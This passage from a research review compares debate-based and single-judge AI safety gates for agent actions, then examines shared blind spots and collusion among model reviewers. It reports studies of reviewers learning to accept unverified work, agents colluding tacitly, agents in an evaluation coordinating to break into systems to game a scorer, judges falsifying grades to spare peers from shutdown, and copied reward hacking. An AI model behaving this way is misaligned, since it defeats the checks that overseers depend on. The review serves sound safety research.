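| Qwen3-14B alone, no rubric or screening | 0.520 | $0.60 |
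| Qwen3-14B with rubric and screening, no debate | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| The same with one round of debate | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| The same with three rounds | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Three rounds without the rubric | 0.724 | $3.84 |
| JailJudge, an earlier voting system, on Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | $4.30 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.759 | $9.03 |

Removing the debate from the full system lowered kappa by 0.162, while removing the rubric lowered it by only 0.009. This is some of the best evidence that debate between opposed models can help a safety judge. But judging with three rounds of debate cost more than three times as much as using the same judge without debate, so the extra compute could explain part of the gain.

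The comparison with JailJudge is weak evidence that the debate's advantage comes from more than extra compute. JailJudge cost about as much as the debate and did much worse, but it also did worse than the new system's own judge without debate, which cost less than a third as much. Fairer controls would have been to let that judge vote three times, or to keep the critic and drop the defender.

GPT-4o alone still agreed with people slightly more than the debating small models did, so the debate mainly saved money. Kappa also doesn't show whether the debate reduced missed harmful replies or false alarms. Between 5 and 59% of the replies were harmful, depending on the jailbreak method, whereas a far smaller share of the actions reaching a gate would be dangerous.

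### Four arrangements on the same replies

In *DialogGuard*, Luo and Laban (2025) compared several arrangements of judges directly. They used model replies that people had labelled for five kinds of harm, including privacy violations and manipulation, with 200 harmful and 200 safe replies for each kind. The judges were DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen models.

In *two-agent correction*, a second model reads the first one's score and reasons, agrees or disagrees, and gives its own score. The final score weights the first model's score at 70% and the second's at 30%. In the debate, one model argues that the reply is risky and another that it is safe, in random order, for up to two rounds. A judge scores the reply five times after each round, and the debate ends early if at least four of the scores are close together. The last arrangement is a majority vote among 10, 20 or 40 runs of one model.

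The table gives averages over the three models and four of the five kinds of harm (privacy violations, manipulation, insults and psychological harm). The error rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The last column is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one.

| Arrangement | Model calls | Harmful replies missed | Safe replies flagged | AUC |
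|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | 8% | 39% | 0.81 |
| Two-agent correction | 2 | 6% | 33% | 0.85 |
| Debate | 7 to 19 | 1% | 67% | 0.82 |
| Vote among ten runs | 10 | 7% | 38% | 0.81 |

Debate missed almost no harmful replies, but it flagged two-thirds of the safe ones. It was less accurate than the single judge with every model and on every kind of harm, including discrimination, which the table omits. The AUC barely changed, which suggests that debate made the judge more likely to flag any reply without making it noticeably better at telling harmful replies from safe ones. Lowering the single judge's threshold for flagging would probably have had much the same effect with only one model call.

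Two-agent correction reduced both kinds of error and used the least compute of the three additions, so extra compute can't explain its lead. The second model works much like a critic that can agree with the first judge. It seems to help most when the first judge is too lenient in some cases and too strict in others, because it can raise or lower the score, whereas a challenger always pushes towards blocking.

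### Advocates who argue from a written policy

Both sides in those debates relied on their own sense of what is harmful. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) requires both sides to argue from a policy. Software finds the policy passages most similar to the reply being judged and gives them to both sides. An attacker argues that the reply breaks the policy or could lead to real harm. A defender argues that the reply complies, that an exemption such as research applies, or that practical obstacles would prevent harm. After two rounds, a judge rates the policy breach and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe.

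Across eight test sets totaling 1,820 cases, CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy with the model GPT-OSS-20B. A single judge told to reason first scored 85%, and a vote among several agents scored 86%. With Llama 3 70B, all three scored 86%.

The differences were much larger on a separate set of replies that three people had labelled under one of the policies CourtGuard uses. With GPT-OSS-20B and one round of debate, CourtGuard missed 4.3% of harmful replies and flagged 10.9% of safe ones. The single reasoning judge, which had no policy, missed 21.4% and flagged 21.0%. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a single model that OpenAI designed to apply written policies, missed 9.9% and flagged 6.9%, and its overall accuracy was almost identical to CourtGuard's. Both also scored 90% on 100 Wikipedia edits, some of them vandalism, when given Wikipedia's policy. A plain judge scored 86%.

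Another test suggests that the policy was the main source of the gain. On three of the larger test sets, Suleymanov and colleagues compared a baseline that retrieved no policy with a two-round debate that could cite one policy. The debate changed accuracy by −1.8 to +2.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the test set. Adding a second policy document to the debate then raised accuracy in all six cases, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. They did not test a single judge with the same retrieved passages, which would have shown how much the debate itself contributed.

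For a gate, it is simpler to write the rules down and give them to the single judge. In the branch-cleanup case, the rule might be that a general request to tidy up does not authorise changes to shared branches. A defender and a challenger would then have less to argue about, because the rule defines what "clean up" covers.

### Juries and judges with opposite leanings

In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) used model judges to choose the better of two answers, not to assess safety, but they tried to separate the effect of a jury from that of the rest of the courtroom design. In the shorter version, three advocates for each answer write a defence, a judge scores the combined defences, and five jurors vote, each with an assigned background such as social work or business. In the longer version, one advocate for each answer argues for up to five rounds, and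 the debate stops when the judge's scores settle or the token limit is reached.

With GPT-4 Turbo in every role, a single judge agreed with human preferences 72.5% of the time on a set of conversation questions. The shorter version reached 85.1% with 3.6 times as many tokens as the single judge, and the longer version reached 86.3% with 5.5 times as many. Of the shorter version's 12.6-point gain, 8.8 points came from using five jurors instead of one, and 3.8 came from the assigned backgrounds.

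The jurors account for the whole 8.8-point gain, because the one-juror version scored exactly the same as the single judge. Either the advocates didn't help, or that version had no advocates and the 8.8 points include their effect. The gain is also large for five copies of one model, which usually make many of the same errors. With Llama 3 70B in every role, the cheaper version gained only 5.6 points over a single judge.

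*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses debate earlier, to check artificial examples for training a small guard model. One model writes an example with an intended label, and an advocate always defends that label. Two judges read the example and the advocate's case, for at most two rounds. One judge applies the rule broadly, to catch every possible violation, and the other applies it strictly. The software keeps the example only if both judges accept the label. Otherwise, the first model rewrites it in response to their objections.

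In one comparison, a model trained on examples that had passed this check was right on 85% of human-curated test cases. Accuracy was 58% with unchecked examples and 53% when a single model had criticised and rewritten its own examples. The advocate has no opponent here, and the main disagreement is between the judges. Mazza and Levi did not test the two judges without the advocate, so much of the benefit may come from requiring judges with opposite leanings to agree.

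Such a strict requirement suits training data, because a model can easily write another example to replace a good one that the judges reject. In a gate, it would act as a veto rule and cause more false positives. Holding the debates in advance would transfer better. On a task of checking whether an agent's plan followed its instructions, training raised the accuracy of the small model GPT-4.1 nano from 52% to 93%. GPT-5 mini, which had run the debates, scored 92% as a single judge. An operator could therefore run debates only while preparing the training data, then use the small trained model as the single judge for every action.

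### Contests between attackers and defenders

In security testing, a *red team* attacks a system and a *blue team* defends it. Automated versions, like an adversarial pair, have two opposed models and a judge, but the two sides act instead of arguing. In the platform described in *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), the red side sends an input to a target model in each round. The blue side blocks the input, rewrites it or lets it pass, and may also filter the target's reply. The judge then scores what happened.

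The judge in an adversarial pair decides whether an action is dangerous, and that action is fixed before either side speaks. In a red-team contest, the input changes every round, and the result shows how one attacker fares against one defence. Because every input is an attack, the contest gives no false-positive rate, and a defence that blocked everything would have a perfect record.

Some of ACEA's measurements would still be useful in testing a gate. The platform plants known secrets in the target, so the judge can check whether a leak is real. When the blue side blocks an input, the target still generates a reply, which is not delivered but shows whether the block prevented anything. ACEA also records whether the defence stopped an attack or the target refused on its own. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a 100% success rate without blocking anything, because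 the target refused every time. A gate can likewise appear effective because the agent it checks already avoids unsafe actions.

### A proposed court with four roles

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes a more elaborate adversarial judge but says that nobody has run the full design. The design grew out of systems in which models repeatedly rewrote prompts to improve their scores. Model reviewers approved changes that sounded good but made performance worse. Of 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed, 6 had already passed such a review.

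Wahi argues that a single judge tends to be lenient because it collects facts, weighs them favourably and critically, and decides, all in one pass. The proposal gives each job to a separate role. An *examiner* lists the facts about a piece of code without rating it. An *advocate* argues for the highest score those facts support, and a *challenger* argues for a lower one. An *adjudicator* checks the challenger's findings against the examiner's list and explains its reasoning before giving scores.

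Unusually, some findings have fixed consequences. If the adjudicator confirms a critical resource leak, for example, the code can score at most 2 out of 5 for robustness, however well the advocate argues. A gate could similarly rule out "allow" if the adjudicator confirms that a branch holds a colleague's unmerged work. The adjudicator would still decide whether the finding was true but could not dismiss it as unimportant.

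The proposal would combine an adversarial pair with something close to an evidence gate. It has some indirect support. In Wahi's tests, rewriting a judge's rubric stopped helping after a while, and the only reliable gain came from making the judge reason before it scored. Wahi also warns that four calls cost more than one and that debate may raise confidence without raising accuracy. If the full design worked, the fixed consequences might contribute more than the arguments, so a test would need a version with the caps but no advocate.

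### How researchers measure judges of actions

Better tests exist for single judges, including some that use proposed actions. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) collected 324 actions by agents that operate a desktop computer. The judge sees the user's request, a screenshot with a structured description of the screen, and the next action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. People given the same information had labelled 80 actions as allowed, 116 as unrelated and 128 as unsafe.

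Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 79.9% accuracy. A gate would block both unrelated and unsafe actions, so confusing those two labels does not change what it blocks. Judging from the published scores, Gemini wrongly blocked about 3 of the 80 actions it should have allowed and let through about 24 of the 244 it should have blocked. Its accuracy was only 50% on 58 actions from tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to clear YouTube history when the browser also held other history that the user would want to keep. No other judge exceeded 57% on these actions.

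Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then used Gemini as a gate in 45 complete tasks of this kind. The agent could revise a blocked action twice before the task ended.

| Outcome | No gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with a safety violation | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 |

The gate turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. A judge that performs well on individual actions may therefore change little in practice. Results may also not transfer between test sets. DeAction, a gate that had scored 84% on its developers' benchmark, scored 58% on this one and flagged only 21% of the unsafe actions.

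In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for tool calls and trained a single model, TS-Guard, to judge each call from the session history. When they returned its feedback to agents under prompt-injection attack, harmful calls fell by 65% on average and the agents completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks. They also compared TS-Guard with more elaborate guards that work through checklists. One of these, AGrail, took about eight times as long per check, and *ToolSafe* reports that it performed substantially worse. The comparison favours TS-Guard because the checklist guards were designed for narrower settings.

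*ScopeJudge* (2026) tests gates for agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses within agreed limits. It uses the same written policy for eight judge models and varies only how much context the judge receives, in five steps. At the fullest step, the judge has everything the human graders had, but is also more exposed to text an attacker may have planted. This design is a useful model for comparing protocols, but nobody has added a defender and a challenger to a comparison of this kind.

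### The missing experiment

A fair test would give every protocol the same proposed actions, policy, and session record, and about the same number of tokens. Comparing the adversarial pair with each of the other protocols would test something different.

| Compared with the pair | Question |
|---|---|
| One judge with the pair's full token budget | Would more reasoning do as well? |
| One judge asked to decide again, with no objection | Does a second look explain the gain? |
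| A critic free to agree, then a judge | Do fixed roles and a defender help? |
| Three separate judges, by majority and by veto | Do arguments beat independent verdicts? |
| A challenger whose objections must pass a mechanical check | Does persuasion add anything to evidence? |

The basic single judge, with one short call, would show how much any of this improves on the simplest gate.

The actions should come from real sessions. If 0.2% of them are dangerous, finding 500 dangerous ones would mean labelling about 250,000 actions. It would take less labelling to collect 10,000 harmless actions from ordinary use and 500 dangerous ones from incident logs and near misses, then measure the error rate on each set. Researchers could use those rates to calculate the results for any base rate. The dangerous actions need to be as subtle as those that occur naturally, which is hard to achieve with cases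 written for a test.

Labelling would take more care than in most safety benchmarks. Researchers could run each action in an isolated copy of the system to see what the action does. To find out whether the user consented to it, they would have to ask the user who made the request, preferably before that user sees any model's verdict. A label from anyone else would only reflect that person's interpretation of "clean up old branches".

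A debate can make a judge stricter without making it better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, so every protocol should produce a risk score as well as a verdict. Using a separate set of actions, the researchers would set each protocol's threshold so that all of them block the same share of harmless actions, say 0.4%. They could then compare false-negative rates. Suppose that, of all dangerous actions, 8% are caught only by the pair and 3% only by the other protocol. With 500 dangerous actions, the experiment would have about a 90% chance of detecting that five-point difference.

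A pair of judges that is more accurate than a single judge on a balanced test set can be less accurate when dangerous actions are rare. For example, a single judge might miss 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly block 0.4% of harmless ones, while a pair misses 12% and wrongly blocks 1%. On a test set split evenly between dangerous and harmless actions, the pair is 93.5% accurate and the single judge 91.3%. In 10,000 ordinary actions, 20 of them dangerous, the pair stops one more dangerous action but blocks about 60 more harmless ones. An operator might accept those extra blocks for irreversible deletions but not for every shell command.

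Researchers should then test the best protocols on complete tasks, as in OSGuard, because agents respond to being blocked. They would count unsafe completions, abandoned tasks, delays and questions to the user. They should also test a gate that sends back actions at random, and repeat the tests with different models in the three roles.

Running all these protocols on 10,500 actions would take roughly 160,000 model calls, so labelling the actions is probably harder than running the models. The pair would be worth using if it missed fewer dangerous actions than both the critic and the vote, with equal tokens and an equal false-positive rate. If it beat only the single judge with one short call, the improvement would more likely be due to extra compute.

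## Shared blind spots and collusion

An adversarial pair works only if its two models check each other, and this can fail in two ways. The models may have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of case that both misjudge for the same reason without coordinating. They may also engage in *collusion*, coordinating openly or tacitly against the purpose of the check. Either failure can let a dangerous action through without a serious objection, but the remedies differ. Replacing one model may fix a shared blind spot, whereas collusion depends more on the models' incentives to agree and their memory of earlier cases.

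The evidence for shared blind spots is much stronger than the evidence for collusion between reviewers. The closest thing to evidence of collusion comes from a single experimental game, which had no defender or challenger.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. Their data included the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

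Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for the models' accuracy. Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Part of the reason may be that strong models fail mainly on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Still, an operator who picks two leading models from different developers can't assume that they will make different mistakes.

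Kim and colleagues also used each judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own developer. A judge that reviews an agent's actions might likewise approve mistakes it would have made in the agent's place.

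*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and co-authors, used a finer measure of similarity, which, according to Kim and colleagues, corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Goel and co-authors found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. Neither paper gives an error correlation that would apply to a gate, where what matters is how often two judges are wrong about the same action.

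A different kind of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two *decision models* with three language-model judges on 5,003 judgements about essays, chatbot replies and other writing. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

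Some of these errors may reflect different standards. On most of the graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions. The same problem arises at a gate when a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", since two models may agree on what the phrase means but not interpret it as the user does.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried sending only the decision models' least confident verdicts to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, partly because the language models made many of the same mistakes as Jev.

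### What opposite roles can bring out

Giving two models opposite roles changes what they look for and write, but doesn't give them new knowledge. Suppose a line in a configuration file shows that one of the five redundant branches supplies a test website, which will go offline if the agent deletes the branch. If neither model understands the line, the challenger will still object to the deletion, but on other grounds. The judge may reject those objections and approve the deletion with more confidence than if it had heard no debate.

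Opposing roles can help when both models would understand the line but neither would mention it if asked a general question about safety, because the challenger may raise it while looking for objections. But if only the defender understands the line, its role gives it a reason to stay silent. Michael and colleagues note that their experiments do not show that debate brings out everything the debaters know.

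This limits the benefit. Suppose a single judge misses 17% of dangerous actions, including 10% whose danger it could not recognise even if it looked. A challenger built on the same model could at best catch the other 7%. To learn which kind of miss is more common, an operator can take actions the gate wrongly allowed and ask the model directly about the overlooked fact, such as whether anything depends on the branch. If it usually answers correctly, a challenger might help, but so might adding that question to the single judge's instructions.

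### Preference for familiar work

Models also tend to favour answers from their own family, which is a problem if the judge is related to one of the advocates. This bias is hard to measure because a family's answers may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers. In 9,312 judgements by four families of models, each family's judge supported that family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did, even though no judge assessed its own answers. A simpler comparison would have made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

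Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar preference in judges of medical answers. Hiding which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so most of the preference apparently didn't depend on the judges being told the author. These results are evidence of a shared bias and show no sign of collusion.

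A judge from the same model family as the defender could lean towards allowing the action. Using one model for both advocates avoids this, because any preference the judge has for that model's style applies to both sides. Using advocates from two families and a judge from a third reduces the problem without making the advocates identical.

A larger effect can arise when a model reviews an action in the same conversation that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and tool use, so their experiments are more relevant to a gate than most. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction if they reviewed it in the conversation where they had written it. In another, the chance that a model rated working code above faulty code fell from 99% in a new conversation to 89%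 when it rated the code in the same reply that produced it.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its own, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was much weaker when the action came from another model, so a test that uses a fixed set of other models' actions can miss it. Khullar and colleagues distinguish the bias from deliberate collusion, though the effect on a gate is similar. To remedy it, the operator only has to present the action to the reviewer in a new conversation.

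### Why zero-sum rewards discourage collusion

Two models in a zero-sum debate cannot both gain by colluding, because their rewards sum to zero whatever they agree to do. For example, the winner might earn 1 and the loser −1. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used a rule of this kind, under which exactly one side wins.

The protection disappears if the models also gain from something outside the debate. Suppose both receive a bonus of 3 whenever the action runs. The challenger then gets 2 if it loses and the action runs, but only 1 if it wins and the gate blocks the action, so it does better by losing on purpose. The game can also stop being zero-sum if effort lowers a model's payoff, because both models can then gain by arguing superficially.

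A prompted pair has no such rewards, so the challenger has no incentive to collude, but its opposition depends entirely on how well it follows its instructions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists this dependence as a limitation of simple debate, which assumes that both debaters will faithfully act as adversaries.

### Reviewers that learned to skip the check

Rewards that are not zero-sum can make reviewers lenient. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied a game in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work, over ten episodes. Agents may accept the work only after receiving the complete log of the other agent's tool calls. Their messages are too short to carry the log, so under this rule they must always reject. But they earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, and it was correct about 87% of the time. Accepting without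 evidence therefore earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting earns 1.3.

No agent accepted unverified work in the first episode. After repeated feedback that their rejections were wrong, the agents wrote private notes relaxing the rule, and by the sixth episode every agent had broken it at least once. Over all ten episodes, both agents accepted unverified work 65% of the time.

Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although two agents could reach the same habit separately by learning from the same feedback. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a version of the game with three models and found that some pairs of DeepSeek and Gemini agents openly agreed to accept each other's work. This is direct evidence of collusion between reviewers, though the game's rewards favoured it. GPT-6-Luna pairs made no open agreements, so their behaviour only makes collusion plausible.

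Once each pair had formed the habit of accepting unverified work, Cahyono saved its history and then changed one thing at a time. After a notice that the rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted unverified work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini. When a fresh agent replaced one of the pair and there were no rewards, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the old agent usually kept breaking it. With rewards, the habit returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer was a different model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit every time.

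Memory and feedback produced this habit, and reviewers have neither if the gate starts each review in a new conversation and doesn't tell them how earlier verdicts turned out. Training the reviewers on outcomes could bring the habit back. Luo and colleagues show that if a correct verdict earns 1 point and 87% of the work is correct, the extra penalty for a wrong acceptance must exceed about 11 points to make rejection worthwhile. In the earlier example, where 99.8% of an agent's actions are harmless, their formula puts that threshold at 996 points.

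They instead trained a model with rewards for following the evidence rule. The model lost a point for accepting work without the log, whether or not the work was correct, and received no penalty for rejecting it. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65% to 1%. When the complete log arrived, the trained agents accepted the work about as often as before, so they had not learned to reject everything.

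### Indirect evidence of collusion

Models can also coordinate without messaging each other. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two agents built on a small DeepSeek model set prices for competing firms. They charged $1.67 on average, between the competitive price of about $1.47 and the monopoly price of $1.93. Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised prices further but lowered profits, which suggests that the instruction mostly made them price badly.

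The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to make the agents more or less collusive. None of seven judge models could detect the change from the agents' written reasoning, so reading an advocate's reasoning may not reveal collusion in a gate. But these agents were sellers who both profited from high prices, so the experiment makes tacit collusion between judges plausible only where both would gain from agreeing.

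Luo and colleagues recount a more alarming case that occurred outside any study of collusion. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation used a software repository as a message board and jointly broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation was supposed to keep the agents apart, and they were trying to make its scorer pass tasks that could not be solved. They coordinated against a check, but they were being evaluated rather than acting as judges.

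Model judges might collude out of concern for other models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models comforted, helped or protected other agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often for agents from their own family, while Grok 4.3 did so less often for other Grok agents. Averaged across settings, the differences were at most 13 percentage points. Comforting an agent is very different from approving its dangerous action, and Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has established a link between this behaviour and collusion in current models. Their results make such a link somewhat more plausible.

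*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested a situation closer to judging. Models graded another agent's work, knowing that a low score would lead to the agent's shutdown, and some falsified the grade. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the effect but found no significant difference when a low score would instead get a human employee fired. The behavior therefore looks more like reluctance to cause harm than loyalty among AI systems. It is evidence of bias in the judge, which can occur without any coordination with the agent under review. A gate can avoid this pressure by not telling the judge how a block would affect the agent.

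### Tests that claim to detect collusion

Some researchers try to detect collusion with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that these probes' near-perfect scores are misleading. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

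Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were instructed to collude but refused. One published probe could no longer distinguish colluders from refusers. A probe trained with refusers as examples separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00), but its AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input. Scoring a discussion after the vote is another flaw, because a rule that uses only the votes then gets an AUC of 0.99. That rule can't detect anything before the vote, when a gate would need the warning.

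Reading the discussion isn't enough either. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret goal before the vote. One of the probes, trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude, still reached an AUC of 0.73 without the instruction, but it caught only 45% of attempts when set to raise one false alarm per hundred honest discussions. Nearly all these experiments told agents to collude or trained them to, so they show how hard collusion is to detect but provide little evidence of how often judges would collude unprompted.

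### Conformity and copied cheating

Debaters can drift into agreement without colluding. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) calls this sycophancy, and applies the term both to a debater that abandons a correct answer to keep harmony and to a judge that repeats a confident but mistaken argument. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes the tendency largely to training that rewards agreeable answers. It reports that copies of one model did better correcting their own work separately than debating without guidance. Conformity was one of three causes of this difference, and the importance of each cause varied between models.

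A challenger should concede when the defender is right, so agreement isn't always a fault. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) distinguishes the agreement a model expresses from a change in its own answer. After a debate, a gate could ask the challenger for a private verdict. If the challenger had conceded but would still block the action, the gate should ignore the concession.

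Bad behaviour can also spread by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems with a faulty test. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When GPT-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat.

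Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats still copied them. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody labelled the submissions, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

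In Vaid's results, workers copied one another while the reviewer remained strict. This doesn't show collusion between judges, but it makes it plausible that a judge would become more lenient after reading a list of past approvals. An operator should also keep the details of blocked actions away from other agents, because they can learn a method even from a rejected example.

### Remedies

Using judges from different developers reduces shared errors, but less than one might hope. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At auto mode's March miss rate of 17%, two judges that could each veto an action would both miss about 10.4% of dangerous actions at the higher correlation and 7.7% at the lower one, compared with 2.9% if their errors were independent.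 Retraining the same model with a different random seed is a poor substitute for using a different model. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Two very different models will make the same mistake if both rely on the same faulty record. In the branch-cleanup case, the agent's listing might be out of date and omit a colleague's latest commit. A challenger that read only this listing would miss the commit, but it could find it by running its own read-only git command. The operator should therefore give the challenger another source in addition to the agent's record. Separate conversations and memories prevent the habits Cahyono observed, but they can't correct a shared misunderstanding.

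An operator can plant actions known to be dangerous among the gate's inputs, without running them, and count how often the whole gate allows them. Testing each model alone on the same actions helps identify why the gate allowed them.

| Each model alone | The pair | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the danger | Misses it | Shared blind spot |
| At least one sees it | Misses it in a new conversation | Conformity, or a judge that dismissed the objection |
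| At least one sees it | Misses it only after a shared history | Learned leniency or collusion |

The operator should repeat each test several times because models' verdicts vary by chance. Planted cases can also show whether a remedy has worked. When Cahyono let the agents exchange complete logs and planted faulty work, agents that had been accepting unverified work accepted only 2 of 135 faulty results, and fresh agents accepted none.

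A gate that catches all 200 planted actions could still have a true miss rate as high as 1.5% on such actions. The people who write these test actions may also overlook the same dangers as the models, so the test set should include real incidents that surprised everyone.

The order in which a judge reads two arguments can change its verdict. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases, usually because they preferred whichever came first. A gate can test for this by putting the challenger first in one run and the defender first in another. If the advocates are different models, the gate can also swap their roles to test whether the verdict depends on which model argued each side.

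An "allow" verdict that changes when the models swap roles is too unstable to justify an irreversible action, so the gate should block the action or ask the user. Swapping can't expose a danger that both models miss, because neither will mention it in either role. It also at least doubles the number of calls to the judge, so an operator may want to use it in testing and afterwards only for actions that can't be undone.
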